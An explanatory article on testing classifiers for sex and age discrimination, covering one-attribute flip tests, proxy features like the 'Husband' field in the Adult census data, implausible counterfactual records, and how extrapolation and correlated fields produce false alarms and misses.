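# Testing classifiers for sex and age discrimination: proxy features and realistic counterfactuals

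## The one-attribute flip and the data it is used on

A classifier is a computer program that sorts records into classes, such as loan applicants likely to repay and those likely to default. Banks and employers use classifiers to help decide who gets a loan or an interview. Most classifiers learn their rules from past data, and if past decisions put women or older people at a disadvantage, the rules may well do the same. In one of the most common tests for this, the tester changes the person's sex or age in a single record, leaves the rest of the record alone, and checks whether the decision changes.

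The one-attribute flip changes a single field in a person's record, such as sex or age, to test whether a classifier's prediction changes. For example, the eighth record in the Hugging Face copy of the Adult census data, a collection of US survey responses from 1994, describes a white man of 52 who finished high school and works for himself, 45 hours a week, in an executive or managerial occupation. He is married, the relationship field reads "Husband", and his income is above 50,000 dollars a year. Suppose a classifier trained on data like these correctly predicts that he earns more than 50,000 dollars. To test whether the prediction would differ if he were a woman or twenty years older, a tester replaces "Male" with "Female", or 52 with 72, and runs the classifier again. Every other field stays the same, so the female version is still listed as "Husband" and describes someone who could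 hardly exist.

Sex and age are protected attributes, characteristics on which the law restricts discrimination. A proxy feature is a field that carries information about a protected attribute. "Husband" identifies a person's sex almost completely, while occupation is only a weak indicator. An unaware classifier does not receive the protected attribute as an input, usually because its developers removed the column in the hope of making it fair. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fairness Testing*, a survey of 100 papers, that the proxies remain. The one-attribute flip can never change an unaware classifier's decision, however much weight the classifier gives to "Husband", because the tester changes a field that the classifier does not receive.

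### Discriminatory pairs and the discrimination rate

Write a record as x and the classifier as a function f, so that f(x) is the decision on that record. Let x′ be a second record that agrees with x in every field except the protected attribute. The two records form a discriminatory pair when

f(x) ≠ f(x′)

The definition depends only on the final decision. Many classifiers first compute a score and then compare it with a threshold, and a flip may change the score a lot without moving it across the threshold. With a threshold of 0.50, a man whose score drops from 0.90 to 0.55 when his record reads "Female" keeps the favourable decision, while one whose score drops from 0.51 to 0.49 loses it, so only the second man belongs to a discriminatory pair. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, defends this dependence on the threshold, arguing that a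 candidate far below it was never at risk of a different outcome. However, a flip test can miss a large and consistent penalty if few records lie near the threshold.

One pair proves that the classifier's decision can depend on sex. The discrimination rate measures how often it does. Suppose a tester runs the classifier twice on each of 1,000 records, once with the record unchanged and once with sex flipped. If the decision changes for 60 records, the discrimination rate is 60/1,000, or 6%. If the records are a random sample, the rate has a margin of error of z√(p(1 − p)/r), where p is the rate in the sample, r is the number of records and z depends on the confidence level. For 95% confidence, z is 1.96 and the margin is about 1.5 percentage points.

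The rate does not show which sex the classifier favours. Perhaps only the male version gets the favourable decision in 48 of the 60 cases, and only the female version gets it in the other 12. The rate would still be 6% if the split were 30 and 30, which most people would regard as a different kind of fault.

Each record in these data has many possible alternative ages but only one alternative sex. Testers usually count a record as discriminatory if any alternative value changes the decision, so the rate for age can exceed the rate for sex merely because there are more ages to try. The same problem affects tests that vary several attributes together. *FairLint-DL* (2026), which presents a tool for finding discrimination in neural networks, reports a discrimination rate of 96.0% for 500 Adult records. But the tool varies 71 ages, five races, two sexes and 42 native countries together, which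 gives 29,820 possible versions of each person. It also counts a record once an information measure of the variation in predictions exceeds 0.1 bits, where the maximum is 1.0. Readers can therefore infer very little from the 96.0% figure about discrimination by sex or age alone.

### Themis and the appeal of the flip

Galhotra, Brun and Meliou (2017), in an earlier paper also titled *Fairness Testing*, gave the test this form and built a program, Themis, to carry it out. Chen and colleagues credit them with the first approach of its kind in software engineering. The user supplies the software, a confidence level, an acceptable error and a schema that lists the input fields and their possible values. Themis draws a random record from the schema and runs the software on it. It then runs the software on the versions of that record that differ only in the attributes under test, and stops at the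 first one that changes the output. It repeats this with new records until the margin of error is small enough.

Testers like the method because it requires little information. They do not need labels (the right answer for each record), because they compare the software's two outputs with each other. Ordinary software tests compare an output with the correct one, but for a question such as who should get a loan, there is often no agreed list of correct outputs. Testers also do not need the software's code or training data, which companies are often unwilling to disclose. Two runs per record are enough, as Barach notes of his own audit, a variant that resets sex, race and an age marker together.

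The one-attribute flip also requires no theory of how sex or age shapes the rest of a person's life. Galhotra and colleagues call what they measure "causal" discrimination, but the cause and the effect are both inside the software. The tester changes an input and observes the output. Yu, Carreon and colleagues (2024), in *FairLay-ML*, contrast this with counterfactual fairness, a stricter notion that requires first drawing a diagram of which variables depend on which. Flipping the attribute is also practical, because real data seldom contain two people who differ only in sex, and a tester who wants such a pair generally has to make one.

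Galhotra and colleagues tested twenty classifiers with Themis, twelve of which came from earlier research on avoiding discrimination. Among the twelve classifiers trained on the Adult data, the rate for sex ranged from below 0.01% to 34.5%. The classifier with the highest rate had been adjusted by its developers to be fair by race. A decision tree (a classifier that follows a branching series of questions) had a rate of 11.27% for sex even though its developers had tried to make it fair by sex. These results are a good reason to test a classifier even when its developers have tried to prevent discrimination.

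Themis draws its records uniformly from the schema, so a combination of values that hardly anyone has counts as much as a common one. Its results therefore do not measure the share of real people whom the software would treat differently. Galhotra and colleagues note that education is correlated with age, and that changing one without the other may produce inputs unlike anything in the real world. They also describe a second way to use Themis, in which the tester supplies records that represent the software's actual users. They defend the wider search on the grounds that a tester who uses only realistic records may miss discrimination that the software is capable of. This is a fair argument for someone looking for faults in a program, but it is less persuasive for a bank that wants to know how many of its applicants have grounds for complaint.

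Group measures compare how often whole groups receive favourable decisions. The simplest standard is demographic parity, which holds when two groups receive them at the same rate: P(f(x) = favourable | woman) = P(f(x) = favourable | man). Checking it requires no altered records, but a rejected applicant cannot learn from the result whether her sex affected her own case. Equal rates can also hide unequal treatment. Galhotra and colleagues imagine a bank that lends to a random 30% of one racial group and to the 30% of another who have the most savings. The rates match, although the bank applies a different rule to each group. Similarly, the decision tree above had a gap between the sexes of only 0.52 percentage points but a flip rate of 11.27%. A classifier can also pass the flip test and still favour one group. If a lender considers only income and savings, flipping age never changes its decisions,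 but it will lend more often to older people if they tend to have more of both. Galhotra and colleagues proved that the gap between groups cannot exceed the flip rate when every combination of values occurs equally often, but no real population is like that.

Later researchers mostly kept the definition and looked for faster ways to find pairs. Random records yield few of them, so most of the later generators for tabular data in the survey by Chen and colleagues search more selectively, for instance near the decision boundary. Sex is tested in 89 of the 100 papers surveyed and age in 41. Du and Chen (2025), in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, still illustrate the idea with a plain flip: a person's age changes from 23 to 33, relationship, type of employer and occupation stay the same, and the predicted income crosses 50,000 dollars. They describe the aim as finding as many such cases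 as possible. The total therefore measures how well the search works and is not a discrimination rate.

Some researchers have begun to adjust other fields. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) updates the fields that depend on the protected attribute when it tests symbolic programs, and uses a version of Themis to test classifiers that learn from data.

### The Adult and German Credit data

Researchers have most often tried these methods on the Adult dataset. Barry Becker and Ronny Kohavi, then at the computer company Silicon Graphics, prepared it as a benchmark for machine learning and donated it to a public repository in 1996. They documented its source only as the "1994 Census database". In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) matched Adult's rows, field by field, against the published records of the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 US households, and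 traced the dataset to the survey's annual supplement.

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) page lists 48,842 people and 14 fields, apart from income. Becker kept only people over 16 who worked at least one hour a week and had more than a token income. Several of the fields matter for tests of sex and age discrimination:

| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Age | Whole years, from 17 to 90 |
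| Sex | Female or male |
| Marital status | Seven values, among them never married, divorced, widowed and three kinds of married |
| Relationship | Husband, wife, own child, other relative, not in family, unmarried |
| Occupation | Fourteen groups, such as sales, clerical work and craft or repair |
| Hours per week | From 1 to 99 |
| Education | Sixteen levels, from preschool to doctorate |

The remaining fields cover type of employer, race, country of birth, capital gains and losses, a second coding of education as a number, and a survey weight. A classifier has to predict from all the fields whether a person's yearly income exceeds 50,000 dollars. According to a copy of the original codebook at Grinnell College, 23.93% of the records are above that amount. Incomes in the data itself differ greatly by sex. By Barach's count, 33.2% of the records are of women, and 10.9% of the women have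 the higher income, compared with 30.4% of the men. People aged forty or over make up 43.8% of the records.

The 50,000-dollar income line has drawn the most criticism. Ding and colleagues point out that the median income in 1994 was 26,000 dollars, and that the line fell at the 76th percentile for the population and the 89th for women. A classifier can therefore be right about most women by predicting a low income for all of them. A standard model in their study was 92.7% accurate on women and 85% accurate overall, whereas classifiers often do worse on disadvantaged groups. When they moved the line between 6,000 and 70,000 dollars, the measured gaps between groups changed substantially, and so did the accuracy lost in closing them. Their experiments concerned group measures, but the same caution probably applies to flip rates, because a flip changes a decision only for people near the classifier's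 threshold, and the income line affects who those people are.

*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris et al., 2022) adds that about 7% of the records have missing values and that respondents to household surveys tend to under-report their income. It also calls the task contrived, since it is hard to see who would need to guess a person's income from these fields.

Ding and colleagues offer ACSIncome as a replacement for Adult. They drew it from the American Community Survey, which is compulsory and much larger. The 2018 edition has 1,664,500 records and keeps Adult's income threshold of 50,000 dollars so that researchers can substitute it directly. Other versions use different thresholds. The data also allow comparisons between states, and the same remedy for unfairness had quite different effects in different states. *Bias Begins with Data* (2025) assembles 44 datasets with a common set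 of tools, although nearly 60% of them come from the United States.

Researchers have been slow to move to other datasets. Fabris and colleagues found Adult in 118 articles on fairness from 2014 to mid-2021, more than any other dataset. In the survey by Chen and colleagues, the two most common tasks are predicting income, the task for Adult, with 49 of the 100 papers, and predicting credit risk, the task for the German Credit data, with 33. Barach and *FairLint-DL* still used Adult in 2026. This is partly habit and partly convenience, since a new method is easier to compare with older ones on the same records.

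The German Credit data describe 1,000 people who received loans from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, with 20 fields for each person and a label for good or bad credit. Age is usable, but Fabris and colleagues warn that nobody can recover the borrowers' sex, because the field that combines it with marital status uses the same code for single men and for women who were married, separated or divorced.

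## How changing one field produces an implausible person

A record is plausible if it fits the patterns of the population the classifier will serve. Changing one field may produce a record that contradicts the dataset's coding, contains numbers that can't all be true, or describes a person who is possible but rare.

Flipping the sex of the married man of 52 produces a female "Husband", which is a coding contradiction. The file format permits the pairing because the UCI Machine Learning Repository lists the values of each field separately. However, Platzer and Krchova (2022), in *Rule-adhering synthetic data*, found that "Husband" goes with male and "Wife" with female in all but four of the 48,842 records. Flipping the sex of anyone with either value therefore creates a combination that almost never occurs in the data.

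Changing one field can also make a record arithmetically impossible. If an employer's files show someone aged 48 with 25 years of service, and a tester changes the age to 20, the new record describes a person who started work five years before birth. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives similar examples of "impossible data", such as retired children and people who graduated from high school before they were born. A survey can redefine "Husband", but these records would be impossible under any definition. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) calls both faults attribute dependency violations, meaning that the fields of a record break a known relationship. A program can catch such a record if someone has written down the rule.

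Records that are possible but rare are harder to deal with. In *Transport-based Counterfactual Models*, De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2021) give the example of a man who reasons that, if he were a woman, he would be 190 cm tall and weigh 85 kg. They consider this false because it turns a typical man into an unusual woman. But women of that height and weight exist, and they have the same claim to a fair decision as anyone else. Changing only the sex in this man's record is a poor way to test how the classifier would have treated him had he been a woman, but it may be a good way to test how the classifier treats very tall women.

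Platzer and Krchova also found that everyone in Adult with a doctorate or professional degree is at least 25, but an exceptional student could finish earlier. They point out that neither a person nor a learning algorithm can tell from the data whether a missing combination is impossible or just hasn't occurred yet. Small samples make this worse. A random sample of 2,000 Adult records would miss all four exceptions to the sex rule about 85% of the time, making the rule look absolute.

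### A 1994 survey and its idea of marriage

The near-perfect link between sex and "Husband" comes partly from the survey's date, 1994, when no US state allowed same-sex couples to marry. By 2019 the American Community Survey had separate answers for an opposite-sex and a same-sex "husband/wife/spouse", according to *Commuting to work and gender-conforming social norms* (2022). Under that coding, flipping the sex of a man coded as an opposite-sex spouse creates no contradiction within his own record, because a woman can also be an opposite-sex spouse. The tester can see the contradiction only by checking the other spouse's record, where sex is still "Female". The 2020 census tables listed in *PHSafe* (2025) also count same-sex married couples separately.

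The four exceptions in Adult may be recording errors. *Pink Work* (2018), a study of same-sex marriage and employment, warns that opposite-sex couples are so numerous that even a low rate of recording errors among them can distort the figures for same-sex couples. A single wrong entry in the sex field could produce a female "Husband".

A plausibility check learned from data will also reproduce the gaps in that data. *Animarium* (2026) presents a synthetic population of Italian cities. The survey data behind it contained 4,525 couples, none of them same-sex, so the synthetic population has none either. A plausibility check built on that population would reject every same-sex couple, although the documentation describes their absence as a limit of the source and doesn't claim that Italy has none.

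People sometimes disagree about what is plausible. Yu and colleagues asked 17 students to change a man's record from the Adult dataset so that it described a believable woman. Some thought a separated person could still be listed as a husband or wife. According to Platzer and Krchova, "husband" and "wife" appear in Adult only in records that list a current marriage.

### Mutual information

Before flipping a field, a tester can measure how closely it is related to the others. Mutual information is a common measure. For two fields X and Y it is

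I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) ln [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

where p(x, y) is the share of records with both the value x and the value y, p(x) and p(y) are the shares with each value separately, and the sum runs over all combinations. If the fields were unrelated, p(x, y) would equal p(x) p(y) everywhere, each logarithm would be zero, and so would the total. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Suppose a dataset contains 100 people:

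| | Husband | Any other value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Women | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

If sex and relationship were unrelated, 60% × 40% = 24% of the records would be of male husbands. The actual share is 40%, so this cell contributes 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.24) = 0.204. The 40 women contribute the same amount. There are 20 other men, fewer than the expected 36, and they contribute 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.36) = −0.118. The cell for female husbands is empty and contributes zero, so the total is 0.29 nats.

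The mutual information is only moderate, even though "Husband" identifies a man with certainty, because it averages over everybody, and knowing that someone is not a husband still leaves much of the uncertainty about their sex. The most that any field could reveal about sex here is 0.67 nats, the uncertainty about sex when 60% of people are men.

The table gives a selection of the values that Dahal and Kacker (2026) published for several datasets in *TabChange*, their work on a neural network that generates altered records. Bank Marketing contains records from a bank's sales campaign, ACS Public Coverage comes from the American Community Survey, and COMPAS concerns criminal defendants.

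| Dataset | Fields | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Marital status and relationship | 0.73 |
| Adult | Relationship and sex | 0.27 |
| Adult | Marital status and sex | 0.12 |
| Adult | Race and country of birth | 0.10 |
| Bank Marketing | Age and job | 0.11 |
| ACS Public Coverage | Sex and having recently given birth | 0.31 |
| COMPAS | Sex and number of prior offences | 0.01 |

The values appear to be in nats, because they reach 0.69 for sex and 1.10 for race, the natural logarithms of 2 and 3, in an artificial dataset that Dahal and Kacker designed to have very strong relationships. About a third of the people in Adult are women, so the maximum for sex in that dataset is roughly 0.64. On average, the relationship field therefore removes about 42% of the uncertainty about a person's sex, and marital status about 19%.

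The 0.73 for marital status and relationship matters when a tester repairs a record after flipping its sex field. A tester who replaces "Husband" with "Wife" can leave marital status as it is, but one who chooses "Unmarried" must also change marital status, because the record still lists the person as married.

Dahal and Kacker treat a relationship as weak when its mutual information is 0.1 or less, and then flip the attribute. This threshold can hide conflicts that affect few people. If a company has 1,000 employees, half of them women, and ten of the women are on maternity leave, the mutual information between sex and leave is only 0.007. Yet flipping the sex in any of those ten records produces a man on maternity leave.

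### Conflicts among three fields

Mutual information between pairs of fields can also miss a conflict that appears only when three fields are combined. For example, it is ordinary for a 30-year-old to have a doctorate, for a 30-year-old to have worked full-time for twelve years, and for someone with a doctorate to have worked full-time for twelve years, but a 30-year-old with both the doctorate and the twelve years of work would be extraordinary.

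Changing one field can produce a contradiction even when the mutual information between every pair of fields is zero. Suppose a survey of couples records each person's sex, their partner's sex, and whether the couple is same-sex or opposite-sex, and that the four combinations of the partners' sexes are equally common. A person's sex then gives no information about their partner's sex, and neither gives any information about the type of couple. But any two of the fields determine the third, so changing only the person's sex always produces a contradiction. To detect this, the tester has to measure how much information the other two fields together give about the person's sex, which here is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

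The German Credit data may contain conflicts of this kind. Dahal and Kacker report no association above 0.04 between sex or age and any other field, so changing only sex or age should be safe by their threshold. They then checked the changed records against rules they had mined from the data about which values commonly occur together. Only 45% of records passed after they changed sex, and 43% after they changed age. In COMPAS, where the associations are also low, 99.4% passed after they changed sex.

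Rules that combine several fields could explain the difference. However, the German data have only 1,000 records, so some of the mined rules may be coincidences. Dahal and Kacker compared neural networks that adjust other fields as well, and even the best passed only 85% of the time for sex. The sex field in the original German data is also unreliable.

### Predictions outside the training data

A classifier returns an answer for any record in the right format, including a record of a female "Husband". Training adjusts the classifier until its predictions fit the examples. Where there are no examples, nothing corrects a strange prediction, and the answer depends on how that type of classifier extrapolates, or extends its pattern beyond the examples.

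A small example shows how much the answer can vary. Suppose that, in the training data, 60% of husbands and 60% of wives have a high income, compared with 30% of single men and 15% of single women. Three classifiers reproduce these four figures exactly, and each predicts a high income when its score exceeds 0.50:

| Classifier | Score for a husband | Score for a wife | Score for a female "Husband" |
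|---|---|---|---|
| Tree that first asks whether the person is a husband or wife | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Linear model | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Tree that first asks the person's sex | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

In the tree that starts with marriage, a female "Husband" goes down the same branch as every other married person, and her sex has no effect. The linear model adds a fixed amount for each characteristic. It learned from single people that being a woman lowers the score by 0.15, so it subtracts the same amount from the husband's 0.60. The tree that starts with sex sends her down the women's branch and then checks whether her record says "Wife". It doesn't, so she receives the score of a single woman.

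All three classifiers make identical predictions for every real person in this example, yet the flip test finds a discriminatory pair in two of them. A neural network could give an implausible person almost any score, and a second network trained from different random starting values might give that person a different one.

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, studied this problem in a closely related method. Analysts often measure how much a model relies on a field by shuffling that field's values among the records and checking how far accuracy falls. As in a flip, one field changes while the others stay the same. If the data include both sex and pregnancy, the shuffled records will contain pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

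Hooker and Mentch generated artificial data from a formula, so they knew exactly how much each of ten fields mattered. When the fields were unrelated, shuffling gave the correct ranking for linear models, neural networks and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. When two of the fields were strongly correlated, shuffling still gave the correct ranking for the linear models. For the forests and neural networks, it ranked the two correlated fields above three others that had the same weight in the formula, and often above one that had 20% more.

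They used a simpler experiment to trace the error to extrapolation. The outcome depended on only one field, and a second field was closely correlated with the first but had no effect of its own. The forests predicted well where there were data, but their predictions began to depend on the irrelevant field where one field was high and the other low.

The trees failed because a tree divides the data into boxes and predicts the average outcome of the training records in each box. A box that covers an empty region must extend far enough to include some records, and in some trees those records resemble the altered one only in the irrelevant field. The neural networks failed differently, with the predictions of 100 networks varying more as distance from the data increased.

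Hooker and Mentch also found, in real data on hourly bicycle rentals, that temperature appeared important under the standard shuffling method but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and then trained a new model. These experiments measured the importance of fields across a whole dataset, not the error rate of flip tests on individuals. But flipping "Male" on a husband's record requires the same kind of extrapolation, so there is good reason to expect unreliable answers there too.

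The linear model's success in the simulation is only weak evidence that it would work elsewhere, because the simulated data came from a linear formula. In the income example, the linear model wrongly assumes that the gap between single men and single women also applies to married people.

Later work supports the general point. In *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023), researchers altered classifiers only where data are scarce. Each was at least 99.5% accurate on test records, so accuracy could not distinguish them, but a standard measure of how much each field contributes to a prediction changed significantly. Borgonovo and colleagues argue that extrapolation affects every non-trivial importance measure based on shuffling. *TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for scores that extrapolation has made unreliable.

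### What a flip reveals about the classifier

Defenders of the flip test can reply that it accurately shows how the classifier uses its sex input, whether or not the altered record describes a plausible person. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, a revised version of the earlier paper, allow for this reply. They distinguish a "model audit", which only summarizes what the model does, from their own aim of using a fitted model to learn about the process that produced the data.

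*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) makes a similar distinction for methods that explain predictions, and argues that the right choice depends on the application. Methods that use realistic inputs need an estimate of which values occur together, and *ExplainerPFN* (2026) points out that any errors in that estimate carry over into their results.

The reply is correct but incomplete. If a company states that sex can never affect its classifier's decisions, a single discriminatory pair refutes the statement, even if the altered record is absurd. The pair can also help an engineer find the part of the program responsible, which in the example above is the tree that tests sex first.

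The tree gives husbands and wives the same decision, and the tester obtained a different one only by creating a woman who was not coded as a wife. The pair therefore does not show that the classifier will treat any actual applicant worse because of her sex. If most of the pairs behind a discrimination rate are like this, the rate measures the classifier's behaviour on records that applicants will rarely submit. A flip that leaves the decision unchanged is equally limited evidence, because the tester never entered the value "Wife", and the classifier may respond to it quite differently.

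However, some unusual records belong to real applicants. Very tall women apply for jobs, and a clerk may enter "Female" for a husband by mistake. The classifier will have to classify their records too, and a record made by changing one field can match one of them exactly.

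## How marital status, occupation and hours worked mislead the test

An implausible record distorts a flip test only if the classifier responds to the fields that make it implausible. In the Adult data, marital status, relationship, occupation and hours worked all differ between the sexes and help to predict income, so an accurate classifier will probably rely on them. Flipping the sex in a man's record produces a woman with his values in all of these fields. This can cause a false alarm, where the flip changes the decision but a realistic female counterpart would have received the same decision as the man. It can also cause a miss, where the flip changes nothing but the counterpart would have received a different decision.

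### How far these fields reveal a person's sex

In *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals*, Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2025) merged the Adult dataset's seven marital statuses into three groups, one of which presumably includes divorced and widowed people.

| Marital status | Share of men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|
| Married | 62% | 14% |
| Never married | 27% | 44% |
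| Separated | 12% | 41% |

About two-thirds of the people in Adult are men, so these shares imply that roughly nine in ten of the married people are men. Men make up about 55% of those who never married and 37% of the separated.

The United States had as many wives as husbands in 1994, so the imbalance among married people in Adult cannot reflect the country's married population. Adult includes only people with jobs, which probably removed more wives than husbands, but that is unlikely to explain a ratio of nine to one. A classifier trained on Adult has roughly 2,300 records of married women to learn from, compared with roughly 20,000 of married men.

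Occupation and hours worked reveal less about a person's sex than marital status does. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to predict sex from the other fields. They measured success by AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen man gets a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. With nearly all the fields, including the relationship field, the AUC was about 0.94.

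They then removed age, race, marital status and every field that was strongly correlated with a sensitive one. Only education, occupation, type of employer, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours remained, but the AUC was still about 0.80. Longer hours moved the prediction towards male, and clerical work moved it towards female. The best classifier identified about 75% of people correctly, a modest gain over the 68% it would have got by calling everybody a man. None of these fields reveals a person's sex on its own, but a classifier can combine them to predict it.

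Working time and sex also carry separate information about income, so a classifier that predicts income can benefit from using both. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) describes KDD Census-Income, a related dataset that records weeks worked per year. Women in it tend to work fewer than 26 weeks, but even among people who work all 52, about five times as many men as women have high incomes.

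The relation between sex and income in Adult depends heavily on marital status. *Causal Inference for Social Discrimination Reasoning* (2016) estimates that married women have an advantage of 1.2%, while other women have a disadvantage of 20.2%. Among clerical workers with short working weeks, the estimated advantage for married women is 21.9% and the disadvantage for other women is 29.3%. These figures describe recorded incomes, not a classifier's decisions, but a classifier that learns the same pattern may treat a husband's record quite differently depending on whether the tester changes it to that of a wife or a divorced woman.

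### A false alarm and a miss

Two invented scores show how the errors arise. Each starts at −1.5 and adds points for certain values, and the decision is favourable if the total is above zero.

| | First score | Second score |
|---|---|---|
| Points for "Male" | +1 | 0 |
| Points for "Husband" | +1 | +2 |
| Points for "Wife" | +2 | +1 |
| Total for a male husband | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total for a female "Husband" | −0.5 | 0.5 |
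| Total for a female wife | 0.5 | −0.5 |

With the first score, changing only the sex in a husband's record removes one point and makes a favourable decision unfavourable, so the tester reports a discriminatory pair. But a real married woman would have "Wife" in her record. She gets two points for that, which gives her the same total as the husband and therefore the same decision.

Flipping the recorded sex doesn't change the second score, because "Male" is worth no points. The tester therefore finds no discrimination, even though the score accepts husbands and refuses wives who are otherwise identical.

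In a linear score like this one, let m, h and w be the points for "Male", "Husband" and "Wife". Flipping only a husband's sex changes his total by −m, while also changing "Husband" to "Wife" changes it by −m − h + w. Flipping sex alone therefore leaves an error of w − h, which is zero only when "Husband" and "Wife" get the same number of points.

### Whether the first result is really a false alarm

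The first score adds a point for being male. The larger number of points for "Wife" makes up for this among married women, but single women get nothing to offset it. Suppose that a university degree adds one more point. Among people with degrees, a husband and a wife each score 1.5, a single man scores 0.5 and a single woman scores −0.5. Of the two single people, only the man gets the favourable decision. Both of their records are plausible, so flipping sex reveals real discrimination in this case.

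The alarm is misleading about the husband, because a wife with his qualifications would have received the same decision. But a developer who dismisses it for that reason could overlook how the classifier treats single women. A sensible response is to look for a plausible pair, such as a single man and a single woman, that confirms the suspicion of discrimination.

Calling the result a false alarm also assumes that the man's counterpart is a wife, but only 14% of the women in Adult are married. If the tester compares him with a single woman, her total is −1.5 and the decision changes, though marriage accounts for part of the difference.

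*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) proves that whenever a proxy feature can reveal the protected attribute, one can construct two classifiers that agree on every real person, only one of which fails the flip test. The income classifiers compared earlier are one such pair. If everyone were married, the first score above would form another pair with a score that gives no points for "Male" and two points each for "Husband" and "Wife". This alternative score gives every married person the same total and passes the test. The two scores differ on single people, because only the first separates them by sex.

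### Classifiers that do not receive sex

An unaware classifier passes every flip test because it doesn't use the sex field. If z stands for all the other fields, its decision is g(z) both before and after the flip, so the discrimination rate is exactly zero for any function g, even one that accepts every husband and refuses every wife. The second score above is an unaware classifier, since its points depend only on the relationship field.

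*Fairness Invariants* describes a hiring program that shows how much such a test can miss. The program considers only an applicant's years of experience and college rank, where a lower rank number is better. It hires anyone from a college ranked 5 or better, and anyone whose years of experience minus college rank exceeds −5. Ethnicity is not an input, but a second program, which generates the applicants, adds 5 to the college rank of one ethnic group.

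An applicant with a college rank of 15 and 11 years of experience scores −4 and gets the job. If the applicant belonged to the other group, the rank would be 20, the score would be −9 and the program would reject them. Among 30,000 generated applicants, adjusting college rank along with ethnicity changed the decision for 2,250, or 7.5%. Changing ethnicity alone would have changed none. The testers knew exactly how to adjust the rank because the program that generated the applicants contained the rule, but testers who work with real people have no such rule.

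Sonna and Grastien look for the values in a person's record that are enough to guarantee the decision, whatever the other fields contain. In an example from the German Credit data, five facts guarantee that a man is classified as a good credit risk. None of them is his sex, but they include being single and wanting the loan for a car, and the data contain no single woman who borrowed for a car. The five facts together therefore apply only to men, so they classify the decision as proxy discrimination. The example is less convincing as evidence about the bank, because such women may be missing from the data only because the sex field is unreliable.

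### How often the flip is wrong

Yu and colleagues tried to measure the error rates on Adult. They generated about 8,000 test cases with a method similar to Themis's, picked 100 at random, and adjusted the related fields by hand wherever flipping sex had made a record unnatural. They then compared the results before and after adjustment. They report a false positive (false alarm) rate of 20.4% and a false negative (miss) rate of 27.5%.

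The published account gives percentages without the underlying counts. However, groups of 49 and 51 are the only division of 100 cases that produces these figures. Under the usual definitions, the counts would be:

| After adjustment | Plain flip changes the decision | Plain flip does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions differ | 37 | 14 | 51 |
| Decisions are the same | 10 | 39 | 49 |

On this reading, which follows the usual definitions, the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases in which the flip raised an alarm, 10 out of 49. This reading fits better than the alternative of dividing by the flip's own results, which would make 10 of 49 alarms false and 14 of 51 clean results wrong. In that case 79.6% would be the share of alarms that were correct, but Yu and colleagues list it under true negatives. Either way, the plain flip was wrong in 24 of 100 cases.

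In one of the false alarms, the classifier predicts that a Black man who works 80 hours a week as a cleaner, and whose relationship is "Husband", earns more than 50,000 dollars. Changing only his sex lowers the predicted income, but changing "Husband" to "Wife" as well restores the higher prediction. The first invented score follows the same pattern.

The rates are rough because there are so few cases. The 95% confidence intervals are about 11% to 34% for false positives and about 17% to 41% for false negatives. The rates also depend on judgement, since Yu and colleagues decided by hand which fields to adjust and do not report how often different judges agreed.

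In ordinary use, a larger share of the alarms would probably be false. In this sample, the decisions differed after adjustment in about half the cases, far more than most testers would expect among real applicants. If they differed for only 50 out of 1,000 people and the error rates stayed the same, the flip would detect about 36 of the 50 and raise about 194 false alarms among the other 950. More than four out of five alarms would then be false.

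Yu and colleagues asked 17 students to change a man's record into that of a believable woman who would receive the unfavourable decision. The students could change up to seven fields besides sex. Nine succeeded, using between two and seven changes. Classmates wrote 12 reviews of their records, and all accepted the woman as realistic. But six reviews objected that she was too different from the original man, for instance because her level of education had changed.

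The students disagreed about whether a separated person could still be a "Husband" or "Wife", and some thought that changing the country of birth produced too different a person. Most tried changing race to Black, which defeats the purpose of a test for sex discrimination because a new decision might then be due to race. The exercise also rewarded students for finding an unfavourable decision, which gave them a reason to keep changing fields until they found one.

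### Tests that work through the proxies

Cornacchia and colleagues designed a test that takes account of the proxies directly. It reverses the usual procedure by changing the other fields and checking whether the person's apparent sex changes. The test starts with a woman the classifier refuses. A program generates 100 altered versions of her record that the classifier accepts, and a second classifier predicts the sex of each version. The Counterfactual Flips score is the percentage predicted to be male. The tester repeats this for refused men and compares the two percentages.

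This test can detect problems in an unaware classifier. Cornacchia and colleagues applied it to seven ordinary classifiers that had not received sex as an input. On Adult, refused women usually had to look more like men to be accepted, while refused men seldom had to look more like women. The percentage who had to look more like the other sex was 67 to 79 points higher for women than for men.

However, a classifier that predicted income accurately would produce much of this gap by itself. The shares of men and women with high incomes in Adult imply that about 85% of the high earners are men. One of the two generators that Cornacchia and colleagues used picks its altered versions from real records, so most of the accepted records it can choose from belong to men. The gap also depends heavily on the generator. For a classifier trained to reduce dependence on sex, the gap was 8 points with one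 generator and 54 with the other.

The result can also contradict other measures. With only the six less revealing fields, one neural network had the smallest difference of any classifier between how often it recognized high-earning men and high-earning women, but the largest gap in Counterfactual Flips, at 92 points. A large gap is a reason to examine which fields the classifier uses, but the tester still has to decide whether using them is acceptable.

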